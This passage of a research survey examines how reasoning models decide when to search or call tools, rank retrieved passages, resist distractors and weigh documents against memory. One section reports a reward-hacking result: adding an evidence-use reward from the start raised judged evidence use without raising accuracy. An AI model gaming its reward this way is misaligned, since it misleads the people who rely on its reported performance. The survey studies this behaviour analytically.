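
where $\hat{C}$ is the normalised cost of the attempt, including the price of the queries, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. A wrong attempt earns 0 however cheap it was, so the model can't profit by failing quickly. This puts a search cost into training. On 1,158 hard problems, the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts rose from 21.2% for Qwen3-4B to 46.0% for FlyBy-4B. Much of that rise must come from the stronger models' knowledge, so it doesn't measure how well the 4B model judges when to ask.

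### Knowing that no tool is needed, and calling one anyway

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested the estimate and the behaviour separately. Their KAware benchmark has 1,076 tasks for agents with tools. In 310, every part requires a tool, for example to get live data. Another 398, such as translation and summarising, require none, and 368 have some parts that require a tool and some that don't. A task of this last kind might ask for the capital of France and today's weather there. The agent should answer the first part from memory and call a weather service for the second.

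To measure knowing, the experimenters stop the model from carrying out the task and ask which tools it would need. To measure acting, they let it do the task with the tools available and record which ones it calls. Both scores compare the model's set of tools $X$ with the correct set $T$:

$$J(X, T) = \frac{|X \cap T|}{|X \cup T|}$$

If the agent in the Paris example calls the weather service and also looks up the capital, one of the two tools it used is correct, so it scores 0.5. On a task that needs no tool, the agent scores 1 if it calls nothing and 0 otherwise. A model's joint score for each type of task is the harmonic mean of its scores for knowing and acting, so it has to do well at both to get a high joint score.

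The main result favours reasoning models. GPT-5 averaged 69.7 out of 100, while GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, averaged 54.8. The table also includes three pairs of models that are much more alike.

| Model | Joint score | Knowing, no tool needed | Acting, no tool needed | Acting, tool required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.8 | 27.4 | 52.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 94.2 | 58.5 | 81.5 |
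| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | 53.3 | 29.2 | 23.0 | 92.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking on | 55.7 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct | 42.4 | 8.0 | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 50.5 | 24.6 | 18.9 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, instruct | 55.7 | 39.5 | 21.9 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 56.9 | 40.0 | 22.4 | 95.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only 2.3 points from thinking. It got better at recognising when it didn't need a tool, yet it called one more often. On 42% of the no-tool tasks, the thinking version correctly said when asked that it didn't need a tool and then used one anyway, compared with 23% for the version without thinking. Qwen3-235B gained eight points, mostly from calling tools when it needed them, but it also became much worse at not calling them when it didn't. Thinking seems to have made both models more likely to use tools in general, which helps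 or hurts depending on whether the task requires one.

GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.1 is also almost entirely in what it says when asked. Averaged equally over the three types of task, GPT-5 scored 92.2 for knowing and GPT-4.1 scored 60.5, but their acting scores were 58.9 and 58.0. On the mixed tasks, GPT-5 named the right tools and then used a different set 74% of the time.

Li and colleagues also cite a 9.3-point gain for Gemini 3, but the gain is between two different models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, so it can't be credited to reasoning.

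The benchmark may favour GPT-5 for another reason. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5 on every candidate task and kept only those where it followed the intended pattern of tool use and reached the right answer. GPT-4.1 helped with quality control and judged the final answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that biases from both models may remain in their scores.

A deeper problem is that the labels depend on the type of job and don't measure whether a particular model gets it right. The benchmark labels a tool unnecessary if its job involves none of six things that language models can't handle by themselves, such as live data, private information and heavy computation. On the no-tool tasks, Claude with thinking passed 96.2% and GPT-5 passed 60.8%, although GPT-5 was four times as likely to call no tools. Thinking made Claude call more tools on these tasks, and its pass rate rose by eight points.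 If the tools helped, some of those calls were worth making under the rule that compares $p_1$ with $p_0$, but the benchmark counts them as errors.

The gap between knowing and acting is hard to dismiss because both scores use the same labels. It suggests that developers could improve behaviour by having the harness ask the model which tools it needs before any call, then enforce the answer. *From Knowing to Acting* diagnoses the gap but doesn't test a remedy.

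### Search decisions in commercial products

KAware covers tools of all kinds. For web search alone, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, audited five commercial models with the search tools their makers supply. They wrote 400 multiple-choice questions, each with a "not enough information" option. Half were about textbook facts, such as which treaty regulates the arms trade, and half about details from news stories of 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believe came after the models' training data ended.

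The reasoning models GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions but only 1% of the textbook ones. With search, each got 83% of the news questions right. Without it, they got 37% and 24%, largely because they often abstained. Mistral Small could also search, but did so on only 20% of the news questions. It got 38 of those 39 questions right, but answered "not enough information" on 90 of the 152 where it didn't search. This resembles the behaviour of the models in KAware that judged a task correctly and then acted against that judgement.

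Part of this selectivity comes from how the questions are worded. About 58% of the news questions contained a year, "recent" or another hint about time, while only one textbook question did. With a hint, GPT-5 mini searched 98% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 99%. Without one, the rates dropped to 82% and 77%, and Mistral Small almost never searched. Pathirage and Srijomkwan also score each model on the news questions, adding a point when it searches and answers correctly and subtracting one when it neither searches nor answers soundly from memory. The two selective models averaged 0.83 and 0.85 on questions with a time hint and 0.58 and 0.57 on the others. Time hints can't be the whole explanation, since both models still searched on most questions without one.

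The audit has serious practical flaws, most of which Pathirage and Srijomkwan found in their own code:

- The instructions weren't the same for every model. The researchers meant to tell each one to search only for current information or obscure facts it didn't know, but GPT-5 mini never got that instruction. Grok 4 Fast got it with a stray sentence about invoices.
- The program inferred searches from the structure of each company's output, and nobody checked the inference against raw logs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it recorded a search every time, so that model's search rate is unknown. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate is doubtful too.
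- Some questions were easier to guess than intended. Models that answered news questions without searching were right 69–79% of the time, where blind guessing would give 25%.
- Each model answered each question once in each condition, and some of the answer keys were wrong.

The instruction could partly explain why Mistral Small searched less, since it did receive that instruction. The comparison is also between whole products, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

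The audit is also limited by its choice of questions. Textbook facts and yesterday's news are fairly easy to tell apart because they are at opposite ends of what a model can recall. Questions in between are harder, such as where the director of *Parasite* studied. That is an old fact that one model may recall and another may not, and nothing in the wording signals which. The audit shows that two products had learned a sensible rule about the type of question, but not that they could tell which facts they knew.

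### Counting unnecessary and missing searches

Checking individual searches needs a test that adapts to the model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, built one for agents trained by reinforcement learning and applied it to 7B versions of Search-R1 and a similar system, R1-Searcher, on four sets of multi-hop questions. It works like this:

1. Another model, QwQ-32B, splits each run into steps. Some steps include a search and others only reasoning.
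2. For each search step, the program cuts the run off just before the query and adds an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge. The same trained model then answers without searching.
3. QwQ-32B compares this answer with the one the model reached after its search. If they are equivalent, the search counts as over-search.
4. For each step without a search, GPT-4o supplies a reference answer. If the model's own answer doesn't match, the step counts as under-search.

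By this measure, 27.7% of Search-R1's searches and 20.2% of R1-Searcher's were unnecessary. Of the steps without a search, 34% of Search-R1's and 63% of R1-Searcher's were wrong. On 51% of MuSiQue questions, Search-R1 ran more searches than the question had hops. It got most of those questions wrong, so many of the extra searches may have been attempts to recover from a failure.

A search counts as unnecessary when the model's answer would have been the same without it, even if both answers are wrong. In the decision rule, this amounts to testing whether $p_1$ equals $p_0$ for each question. The under-search test uses only $p_0$. It counts every wrong step as a missing search, including steps that fail because of a logic error no document would fix or because the index doesn't contain the needed fact. So 34% is an error rate, and the share of steps where a search would have helped is probably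 lower.

Wu and colleagues link these errors to uncertainty. They had four 3B versions of Search-R1 answer each question five times and measured confidence by the probability of the least likely word in the search queries. On four sets of questions, the most confident responses were right more often than the least confident in 10 of 16 comparisons and tied with them in the other six. The largest gaps were about six points on Bamboogle and four on HotpotQA.

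Their training method, β-GRPO, turns this into a reward. A rollout earns 1 only if

$$a = a^* \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{w \,\in\, \text{queries}} P(w) > \beta$$

where $a$ is the model's answer, $a^*$ the reference answer and $P(w)$ the probability the model gave to token $w$ of a query. The threshold $\beta$ is 0.4. A right answer that follows a hesitant query earns nothing, while a right answer with no search only has to be right. Training a model this way from the start failed, so Wu and colleagues began with the finished 3B Search-R1 model. After further training with the new reward, it got 34.4% of answers exactly right, averaged over seven question sets, compared with 30.9% after the same amount of training with the ordinary reward. Over-search fell from 21.1% to 19.9% and under-search from 42.0% to 34.7%.

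These gains are small, about the size of the difference between two runs of the same recipe. It is also unclear whether the reward works for the reason given. The probability of a query's words shows how sure the model is of its wording, not how sure it is that it needs to search. A model can confidently write "first president of the United States" without needing the result. The larger effect on under-search fits this reading, because clearer queries would help the model more than better judgement about when to send them.

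### Rewarding each decision

The same group later rewarded the search decisions directly. For *HiPRAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the model write its reasoning as marked steps, so that a program could separate steps with a search from steps without one. During training, the program sends each search query back to the model as a question on its own. If GPT-4.1 mini judges the reply equivalent to what the model concluded after searching, the search was unnecessary. GPT-5 mini checks the steps without a search and marks the wrong ones as under-search. The reward is

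$$R = A(1 - \lambda_f) + \lambda_f F + \lambda_p\, A F\, \frac{N_{\text{good}}}{N}$$

where $A$ is 1 for a right answer and $F$ is 1 for the right format, and both are otherwise 0. $N_{\text{good}}/N$ is the share of steps without either fault, $\lambda_f$ is 0.2 and $\lambda_p$ is 0.4.

In the Search-R1 rollout about Britney Spears, the model found her birthplace in two searches and then made a pointless third one. If the program flags only the third, the rollout earns 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27, whereas stopping after two searches would have earned 1.4. An ordinary outcome reward would be the same in both cases. The bonus applies only when the answer is right, so the model can't earn it through good search decisions alone.

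With this reward, a 7B model answered 67.2% of questions correctly across seven question sets, compared with 61.2% for the same model trained without the bonus. The scoring is lenient because it accepts any response that contains the reference answer. Over-search fell from 5.2% to 2.3% and under-search from 43.3% to 32.6%.

The abstract of *HiPRAG* reports a larger fall in over-search, from more than 27% to 2.3%. The 27% comes from *Search Wisely*, which used a different detector. Under *HiPRAG*'s detector, the 7B model trained without the bonus was already at 5.2%, so most of the apparent improvement comes from changing the measure. The two tests therefore give rates of about 28% and about 5% for similar models. The *Search Wisely* test lets the model see everything it has written and retrieved so far, which makes it easier to answer without the next search, whereas the *HiPRAG* test shows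 it only the query.

Neither detector is obviously right. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* found that models often state a fact correctly in isolation but get it wrong in the middle of a longer argument. The newer detector, which asks for a fact on its own, would classify a search for such a fact as unnecessary even if the search prevented a mistake.

The experiments that removed parts of the reward are more informative than the headline result. They used a 3B model. All figures are percentages.

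| Bonus for avoiding | Right answers | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.3 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| Over-search only | 58.8 | 4.9 | 52.7 |
| Under-search only | 63.3 | 6.6 | 16.9 |
| Both | 64.1 | 4.9 | 38.1 |

Rewarding the model only for avoiding unnecessary searches made it search too little and didn't improve its answers. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from the part of the reward that penalises wrong steps. That part is largely a check by a much stronger model, GPT-5 mini, on whether each step is correct, so the improvement may come as much from GPT-5 mini's knowledge as from a better sense of when to search. With the full reward, however, the 3B model did search less, averaging 1.75 searches per question compared with 2.45 for Search-R1.

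### When neither memory nor documents suffice

A model can also be unable to answer a question even after searching. *KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) sorts questions by whether the model's memory is reliable and whether the retrieved evidence is sufficient, and assigns a behaviour to each of the four cases.

| | Evidence sufficient | Evidence insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Memory reliable | Combine both | Answer from memory |
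| Memory unreliable | Rely on the documents | Decline to answer |

The model's memory counts as reliable for a question if, before this training, the model answers correctly without search in at least 60% of several attempts. The retrieved documents get a separate score. During training, one copy of the model is given the question, these measurements and the desired behaviour, and writes out its reasoning. Another copy, given only the question, learns to reproduce that reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning runs at the same time, with a penalty for declining a question the model should be able to answer.

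The written reasoning gives the model an example of how to reach "I don't know", which an outcome reward can't provide. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the question combines clues about a conductor, a Verdi opera and a Danish prince, and has no valid answer. The trained model made four searches, proposed a candidate, reconsidered and declined to answer.

The "unreliability rate" is 100 minus the sum of the answer score and the percentage of questions declined. It fell from 64.3 to 47.6 for a 3B model and from 58.0 to 41.2 for a 7B model, compared with the researchers' previous method, which uses the same four cases without the written examples. Because the rate counts a refusal the same as a right answer, a model that declined everything would score 0, the best possible result. The rate alone therefore can't show how much of the fall comes from better answers and how much from more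 refusals. Feng and colleagues report that refusals rose mainly on the hardest sets, where declining makes the most sense.

The four cases also can't settle whether to search, because nobody can rate the evidence before a search returns it. They describe which source to trust afterwards. A model with a reliable memory could skip the search, but the assigned behaviours don't include that option. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, the question states that one submarine-related ship served in the Royal Australian Navy and asks which organisation HMAS *AE1* belonged to. The trained model ran ten searches before correctly answering that it was the Royal Australian Navy.

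## Judging what a search returns

Suppose a model searches for where Bong Joon Ho studied and gets ten pages. It has to discard irrelevant pages, such as one about the 1982 film *Parasite*, and avoid being misled by others, such as one about Bong's father that mentions Yeungnam University. It also has to base its answer on what the pages contain.

### Scoring one passage at a time

The cleanest evidence on relevance comes from rerankers, which reorder search results. Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, trained Qwen2.5 models in two ways on the same 386,000 examples. One version learned to read a query and a passage and output only "true" (relevant) or "false". The other learned to write a reasoning chain first, using chains from DeepSeek-R1 as examples. Both judge each passage separately, which is called pointwise reranking. A passage's score is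 the probability of "true" compared with "false":

$$R = \frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}} + e^{z_{\text{false}}}}$$

where $z$ is the model's raw score for each word. The program then sorts the passages by $R$. In a third condition, the researchers took the version trained to reason and skipped its reasoning, by filling in a one-line trace in which the model declares that it has finished thinking.

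They tested on MS MARCO, a collection of ordinary web-search queries, and on BRIGHT, twelve sets of harder queries whose right passages may share few words with them. The rerankers reordered 100 passages found by BM25, the word-matching method. The measure, NDCG@10, looks at the top ten places and gives more credit to relevant passages that are higher up:

$$\text{NDCG@10} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \text{rel}_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible order}}$$

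where $\text{rel}_i$ is the relevance grade that human judges gave the passage in place $i$. The table gives averages out of 100.

| Test | Model size | Trained to answer directly | Trained to reason | Trained to reason, reasoning skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 1.5B | 61.3 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| MS MARCO | 3B | 61.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| MS MARCO | 7B | 62.4 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| BRIGHT | 1.5B | 19.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
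| BRIGHT | 3B | 24.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| BRIGHT | 7B | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

The direct version did better in all six comparisons, and at 7B the reasoning version improved when it skipped its reasoning. Reasoning did help on some individual sets, such as the competition mathematics problems in BRIGHT, where the reasoning version scored higher at all three sizes, though no score there reached 6. BM25's original order already scored 27.0 on BRIGHT, partly because its queries included a chain of thought written by GPT-4, and the two smaller sizes made that ranking worse with or without reasoning.

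Reasoning improved the 7B reasoning model's yes/no judgements on four of five MS MARCO test sets, compared with the same model when its reasoning was skipped. Jedidi and colleagues counted every score above 0.5 as a "yes" and computed F1, which combines the share of yeses that were right with the share of relevant passages the model caught. On the 2019 set, the model's F1 was 73.2 with reasoning and 70.2 without. But the model trained to answer directly beat both on all five sets, scoring 75.6 on the 2019 set.

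The reasoning model classified passages better than its non-reasoning version but ranked them worse. Jedidi and colleagues attribute the worse ranking to extreme scores. On the 2019 set, the direct model scored 11.4% of passages between 0.1 and 0.9. The reasoning model scored almost none in that range and 29% above 0.9. In one example, the query asks how to help a jammed finger, and the passage mainly compares jammed and broken fingers, mentioning a splint in passing. In its reasoning trace, the model labels the passage "somewhat relevant", then reasons that it has to choose and outputs "true". It gave the passage a score of 0.999, compared with 0.374 from the direct model.

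To see why this hurts ranking, take one passage with relevance grade 3 and another with grade 1. In the right order they earn $3/1 + 1/1.585 \approx 3.63$. In the wrong order they earn $1/1 + 3/1.585 \approx 2.89$, about 80% of the maximum. A model that gives both passages 0.999 may well be correct that both are relevant, but its scores don't show which should rank first.

Averaging the scores from eight separate reasoning traces restored some of the intermediate values. This raised the 7B model to 59.2 on MS MARCO and 30.7 on BRIGHT, still below the direct model, and took eight times as much reasoning as a single trace.

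### Attempts to repair the reasoning scorer

Jedidi and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters and suggested training on graded relevance. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, followed up on both points with Qwen models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. After training on R1's chains, the direct scorer ranked better than the reasoning scorer in 20 of 21 comparisons across model sizes and test sets. At 32 billion parameters, Qwen3 scored 73.7 directly and 70.1 with reasoning on the 2019 MS MARCO set. Without any reranking training, it scored 67.7 directly and 58.5 with reasoning, so the training data can't fully explain the gap.

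They then tried three repairs:

- Reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct label brought the reasoning models' classification accuracy level with the direct models' in eight of nine cases. The reasoning models still ranked worse, by 0.3 to 3.7 points.
- Training on relevance grades from 0 to 4 helped both kinds of model, and the direct ones stayed ahead.
- Giving the finished reasoning to a separate scoring model narrowed most of the gaps without closing any.

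Chen and colleagues think that written reasoning loses information, because a paragraph ending in a verdict mostly can't express the small differences in relevance that the network's internal numbers can represent. To test this, they trained an 8B model to write its label, then its reasoning, then the label again. Ranking by the score of the early label gave 72.7 on the 2019 set, and ranking by the late one gave 68.2. This fits their explanation, but the late label also repeats a word the model has already written, and that repetition could push the score toward 0 or 1 whatever the reasoning contained.

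### Ranking passages together

Two other groups report that reasoning helps reranking. Both use listwise rerankers, which read about 20 passages together and write a ranking such as "[3] > [1] > [2]". To rank 100 passages, a program moves a window of 20 from the bottom of the list to the top, ten places at a time, so that good passages can move up.

For *ReasonRank*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) built 13,000 training examples from Stack Exchange questions, programming problems, mathematics and web searches. DeepSeek-R1 picked the relevant passages and hard negatives and wrote the reasoning chains and target rankings. The model first learned to imitate these and was then trained with reinforcement learning. The reward combines NDCG@10 with the share of relevant passages that reach the top ten of the window, because the bottom ten drop out. Ranking two relevant passages 9th and 10th keeps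 both but scores only 0.36 on NDCG@10, compared with 0.61 for ranking them 1st and 11th, which loses one.

Liu and colleagues trained ReasonRank's 7B model on the same rankings with and without the reasoning chains. After both imitation and reinforcement learning, the version with reasoning scored 35.7 on BRIGHT and the version without it scored 33.6, so the reasoning added about two points. The training data matter more, since a version trained only on the web searches scored 30.1, slightly below the 30.6 of the search engine's original order.

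Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *REARANK*, trained a 7B listwise model by reinforcement learning alone. They had only 179 queries with human relevance grades, but they drew 50 random sets of 20 candidate passages for each, which gave 12,000 exercises after filtering. The reward measures how much of the possible improvement the model achieved:

$$r = \frac{\text{NDCG}_{\text{new}} - \text{NDCG}_{\text{start}}}{\text{NDCG}_{\text{best}} - \text{NDCG}_{\text{start}}}$$

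If the starting order scores 0.4, the best possible order scores 0.8 and the model's order scores 0.7, the reward is 0.75. Zhang and colleagues then ran the trained model with its reasoning prompt and with a plain one, and did the same with Qwen3-32B, a general reasoning model. BEIR is a mixed collection of searches from outside web search.

| Model | Reasoning | MS MARCO | BEIR | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
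| REARANK-7B | on | 72.0 | 54.6 | 17.7 |
| REARANK-7B | off | 68.2 | 52.9 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 71.6 | 54.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 70.9 | 54.3 | 17.8 |

REARANK's gain is partly an artefact, because the model had never practised ranking without reasoning. Qwen3-32B is a better test of whether reasoning habits carry over to search, because it learned to reason on other problems. Switching its reasoning on changed its ranking scores by less than a point in either direction. In REARANK, longer traces were not associated with better rankings either.

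The disagreement with Jedidi and colleagues most likely comes from the form of the answer. A listwise model outputs an order, so it has no score to push to an extreme, and its reasoning can compare passages with each other. *Re³Rank* (2026), a later reranking study, found a pattern consistent with reasoning helping most when the evidence is spread over several passages, which a pointwise model never sees together. The studies also differ in data and rewards, so the form of the answer is probably not the only cause.

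A search agent's task is closer to listwise than pointwise ranking, because the agent usually reads several results at once and doesn't have to score them. The pointwise failures are therefore weak evidence against using reasoning in an agent. The listwise gains are modest, though, and the larger ones came from models trained to rank.

### What a distractor does to a reasoning model

Hard negatives can do more damage than passages that are merely irrelevant. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyBench to measure this. The benchmark uses eleven existing datasets, covering questions over documents, reasoning problems, alignment tests and tool use. It runs each dataset four times, once clean and once each with a random document, a random chat history, and a hard negative that a language model wrote for that particular question. A filter removed cases in which the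 added text would have helped, leaving 2,766 examples per run.

The table shows the percentage of right answers on two sets of multi-hop questions over documents.

| Model | MultihopRAG, clean | Random document | Hard negative | MuSiQue, clean | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.0 | 74.0 | 31.0 | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
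| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 65.0 | 60.0 | 28.0 | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 75.8 | 66.0 | 29.0 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of these models on clean questions, but hard negatives lowered its MultihopRAG score by 51 points, compared with 7 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. The pattern reverses on the 2025 AIME mathematics problems, where hard negatives lowered Gemini's score by 4.5 points and DeepSeek's by 34.6. DeepSeek also lost far more points on MultihopRAG from a random document than from a hard negative, which is hard to explain. Large-scale reasoning training doesn't reliably make models resistant to distractors.

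It is also unclear whether reasoning training makes the problem worse, because the main results include only reasoning models. Earlier language models might have done just as badly. The hard negatives are also synthetic. Text written to resemble an answer to one exact question may be more misleading than anything a search engine would return, or less misleading than a page someone wrote to deceive.

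*Lost in the Noise* reports a headline drop of up to 80%, but that figure comes from an 8B model that imitates R1's outputs, and from a harmonic mean over the eleven datasets, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. That model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, its overall drop is about 45%, which is still large.

### Agents and longer reasoning under noise

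Lee and colleagues also gave the reasoning models tools, including a retriever and a calculator, and let them work in several steps. These agents beat the plain reasoning models on clean inputs but did worse with any of the three distractors. The researchers suggest that an agent treats whatever a tool returns as reliable, and that a wrong idea from a distractor enters the trace, where later steps and queries build on it. Both causes are plausible for search agents, but the experiment doesn't separate them.

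For the *Parasite* question, the model might read the page about Bong's father, wrongly write that Bong himself attended Yeungnam University, and then search for "Bong Joon Ho Yeungnam University". The results would mention both names because the father taught there, and the model could take them as confirmation.

Lee and colleagues grouped the examples by how closely the distractor resembled the question. As the resemblance grew, the models wrote longer reasoning traces and got fewer answers right. The researchers describe this as inverse scaling, in which more computation goes with worse results. Longer distractors did not lead to longer traces, so the models weren't reasoning more just because they had more text to read. But the researchers didn't vary the length of the reasoning while keeping the distractor the same. A closely matching distractor may cause both the longer trace and the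 wrong answer, in which case cutting the trace short wouldn't help.

In a smaller test, they gave Qwen3-4B simple arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence full of numbers. When the model got a problem wrong, it had put much more attention weight on the irrelevant sentence than when it got one right. This too is a correlation, and a model has to attend to a sentence to reject it.

### Paying the model to find the useful source

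Telling the models how to use the documents rarely helped, and training them to imitate good answers usually made them worse. Reinforcement learning did better. Lee and colleagues trained three models on questions accompanied by distractors, hints, both or neither. The outcome reward is the same for a grounded answer and a lucky one, so they added a second reward, called RARE. The model copies or paraphrases the useful information between two markers in its trace, and it earns this reward if a judge model finds that this information matches the correct reference.

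Under hard negatives, the average over the eleven datasets rose as follows.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Most of the improvement in the two smaller models came from the outcome reward, and RARE added about two points each time. On the three datasets of questions over documents, which are closest to search, RARE beat the outcome reward in only five of nine comparisons, and the 8B model did better without RARE on all three. Lee and colleagues also report that RARE reduced the share of traces misled by a distractor, which is more direct evidence that it works as intended.

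### Whether the answer rests on the evidence

A model can find the right page, ignore the wrong ones and still answer from memory. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, looked for this in agents that had learned to search under outcome rewards, including Search-R1. They checked each run for three links:

1. Does the search query follow from the reasoning just before it?
2. Does the reasoning after a search use what came back?
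3. Does the last piece of reasoning support the final answer?

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the second link. The table gives its verdicts for four 7B agents on HotpotQA, with the share of correct answers.

| Agent | Right answers (%) | Reasoning uses the results (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 56.4 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 43.6 | 23.6 |
| ReSearch | 40.6 | 58.6 |
| DeSA | 42.4 | 16.0 |

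These agents get similar numbers of questions right, but they differ greatly in how much their reasoning draws on the search results. The clearest case is the model trained with the format reward, which helped several base models learn the search loop. This model often read the results and issued another query without discussing them, and kept searching until it reached the limit. The agents scored much higher on the first link, explaining why they searched, than on using what they found. Search-R1 scored 81.7% on the first link for the same questions.

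Zhou and colleagues then added the judgement to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + 0.05\, r_{\text{uses results}} + 0.02\, r_{\text{supports answer}}$$

During training, a smaller model that had learned to copy the judgements of an earlier Claude model scored the second term. The best variant, which left out the last term, raised the average share of correct answers across seven question sets from 43.1% to 44.7%, and the share of reasoning that used the search results from 60.8% to 69.7%.

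There are reasons to doubt both gains. The same model gave the reward during training and scored the use of evidence afterwards, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that model scores highly. The rise in accuracy is smaller than the difference between two groups' runs of Search-R1's recipe. Accuracy rose most on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 38.2% to 42.3%, but the use of evidence barely changed there (34.9% to 35.4%), so better use of evidence can't explain that rise. When the extra reward applied from the start of training, the use of evidence rose to 76.6% while accuracy stayed at 43.3%. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking, and they avoided it by phasing in the reward after the first pass through the data.

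All three checks concern what the model writes, but a model could use a passage without mentioning it, or discuss it at length and answer from memory. A better test is to change the document and see whether the answer changes.

### When a document contradicts memory

What should a model do when a page says one thing and it remembers another? Let $m$ be the chance that its memory is right and $d$ the chance that the document is right, and suppose their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the case in which only the document is right has probability $d(1-m)$, and the case in which only memory is right has probability $m(1-d)$. The document is the better bet when

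$$d(1-m) > m(1-d), \quad\text{that is, when } d > m$$

Suppose a model's memory and a retrieved document disagree. With invented numbers, if memory is 90% reliable and the document 80%, the probability that only the document is right is 0.08 and the probability that only memory is right is 0.18, so the model should stick with its memory. If the fact is obscure and memory is only 30% reliable, the probabilities are 0.56 and 0.06, and the model should follow the document. To apply this rule, the model needs to estimate the boundary of its own knowledge and how far to trust the source.

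*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) starts from the same researcher's earlier finding that models tend to resist a contradicting document on famous facts and accept it on obscure ones. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models also follow a passage less when it is less plausible, and that contradictions lower performance on every kind of task that needs knowledge.

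A false passage can greatly reduce a model's accuracy, even on questions it can answer from memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge. It got 89.2% right normally and 33.7% when a highly plausible passage contradicted that knowledge. The review also cites older results in which models kept to their memory 47% of the time when researchers only swapped one name for another in a passage, but followed the false passage 96% of the time when it was fluent and coherent. A search agent is therefore more likely to be misled by a well-written false page than by a clumsy one.

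None of this isolates the effect of reasoning. Jeripity Venkata comes closer by testing Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking on and off, along with four other models. The experiment used 200 questions, half about very famous people and things and half about very obscure ones, each paired with a false document. In one condition, the model answered first and was then told "I found a source that says" something else. In another, the model was told to answer from its own knowledge and that the document might contain errors. Sometimes the same model followed the document in one condition and rejected it in the other.

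On the 71 occasions when this happened with an obscure question, the two explanations were nearly the same. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and measured the similarity of the remaining text, with identical texts scoring 1. Explanations for opposite decisions scored 0.784, compared with 0.817 for the same decision and 0.140 for unrelated questions. For example, the false document called Tsutomu Seki a politician. Both times, Claude stated that Seki is a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki and teaches guitar, but it partly accepted the false claim once and rejected it the other time.

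Thinking made no reliable difference to this pattern in either model, though the comparison rests on 7 to 13 cases per version. Gemini's hidden reasoning differed more between opposite decisions than its visible explanation did, but Claude's did not. A person who reads the visible explanation to find out why a model trusted a page will often learn only what the model knows about the topic. The models' stated confidence was slightly more useful, but on obscure questions its correlation with whether the model had known the fact was only 0.13, far too weak to serve as the $m$ in the rule.

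### Conflicts between documents

A reasoning model has more evidence to use when documents disagree with each other, because both sides are in the text and it can compare them. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking on and off. Each question came with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They tried that document in five positions, because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input. Accuracy depended less on the document's position with thinking on, but the effect was already modest with thinking off, when the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points in English and 6.3 in Arabic.

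Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which the thinking mode did better. In 25, the mode without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting information in the documents. In 18, it had cited documents but missed the most relevant one. They found no clear reason for the other 22. So at least in this model, thinking seems to fix errors in comparing documents.

That list includes only successes. Li and colleagues did not break down the questions on which thinking did worse, so it is unknown how the errors it fixed compare with those it introduced. The 19 other documents were picked at random from the same dataset, which makes them closer to NoisyBench's random documents than to its hard negatives. A matched test of thinking with hard negatives would show whether a model that compares documents more carefully also reasons its way to accepting a misleading one more often, as the longer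 traces in NoisyBench suggest it might.

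## Deciding when to stop searching

A model has good reason to stop searching when the documents it has found settle the answer, or when further searches are unlikely to. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) describes a RAG system with a separate stopping rule for each case. The system answers in the first case and abstains in the second. In practice, models often keep searching after both rules would have stopped them, and sometimes they stop before either rule applies.

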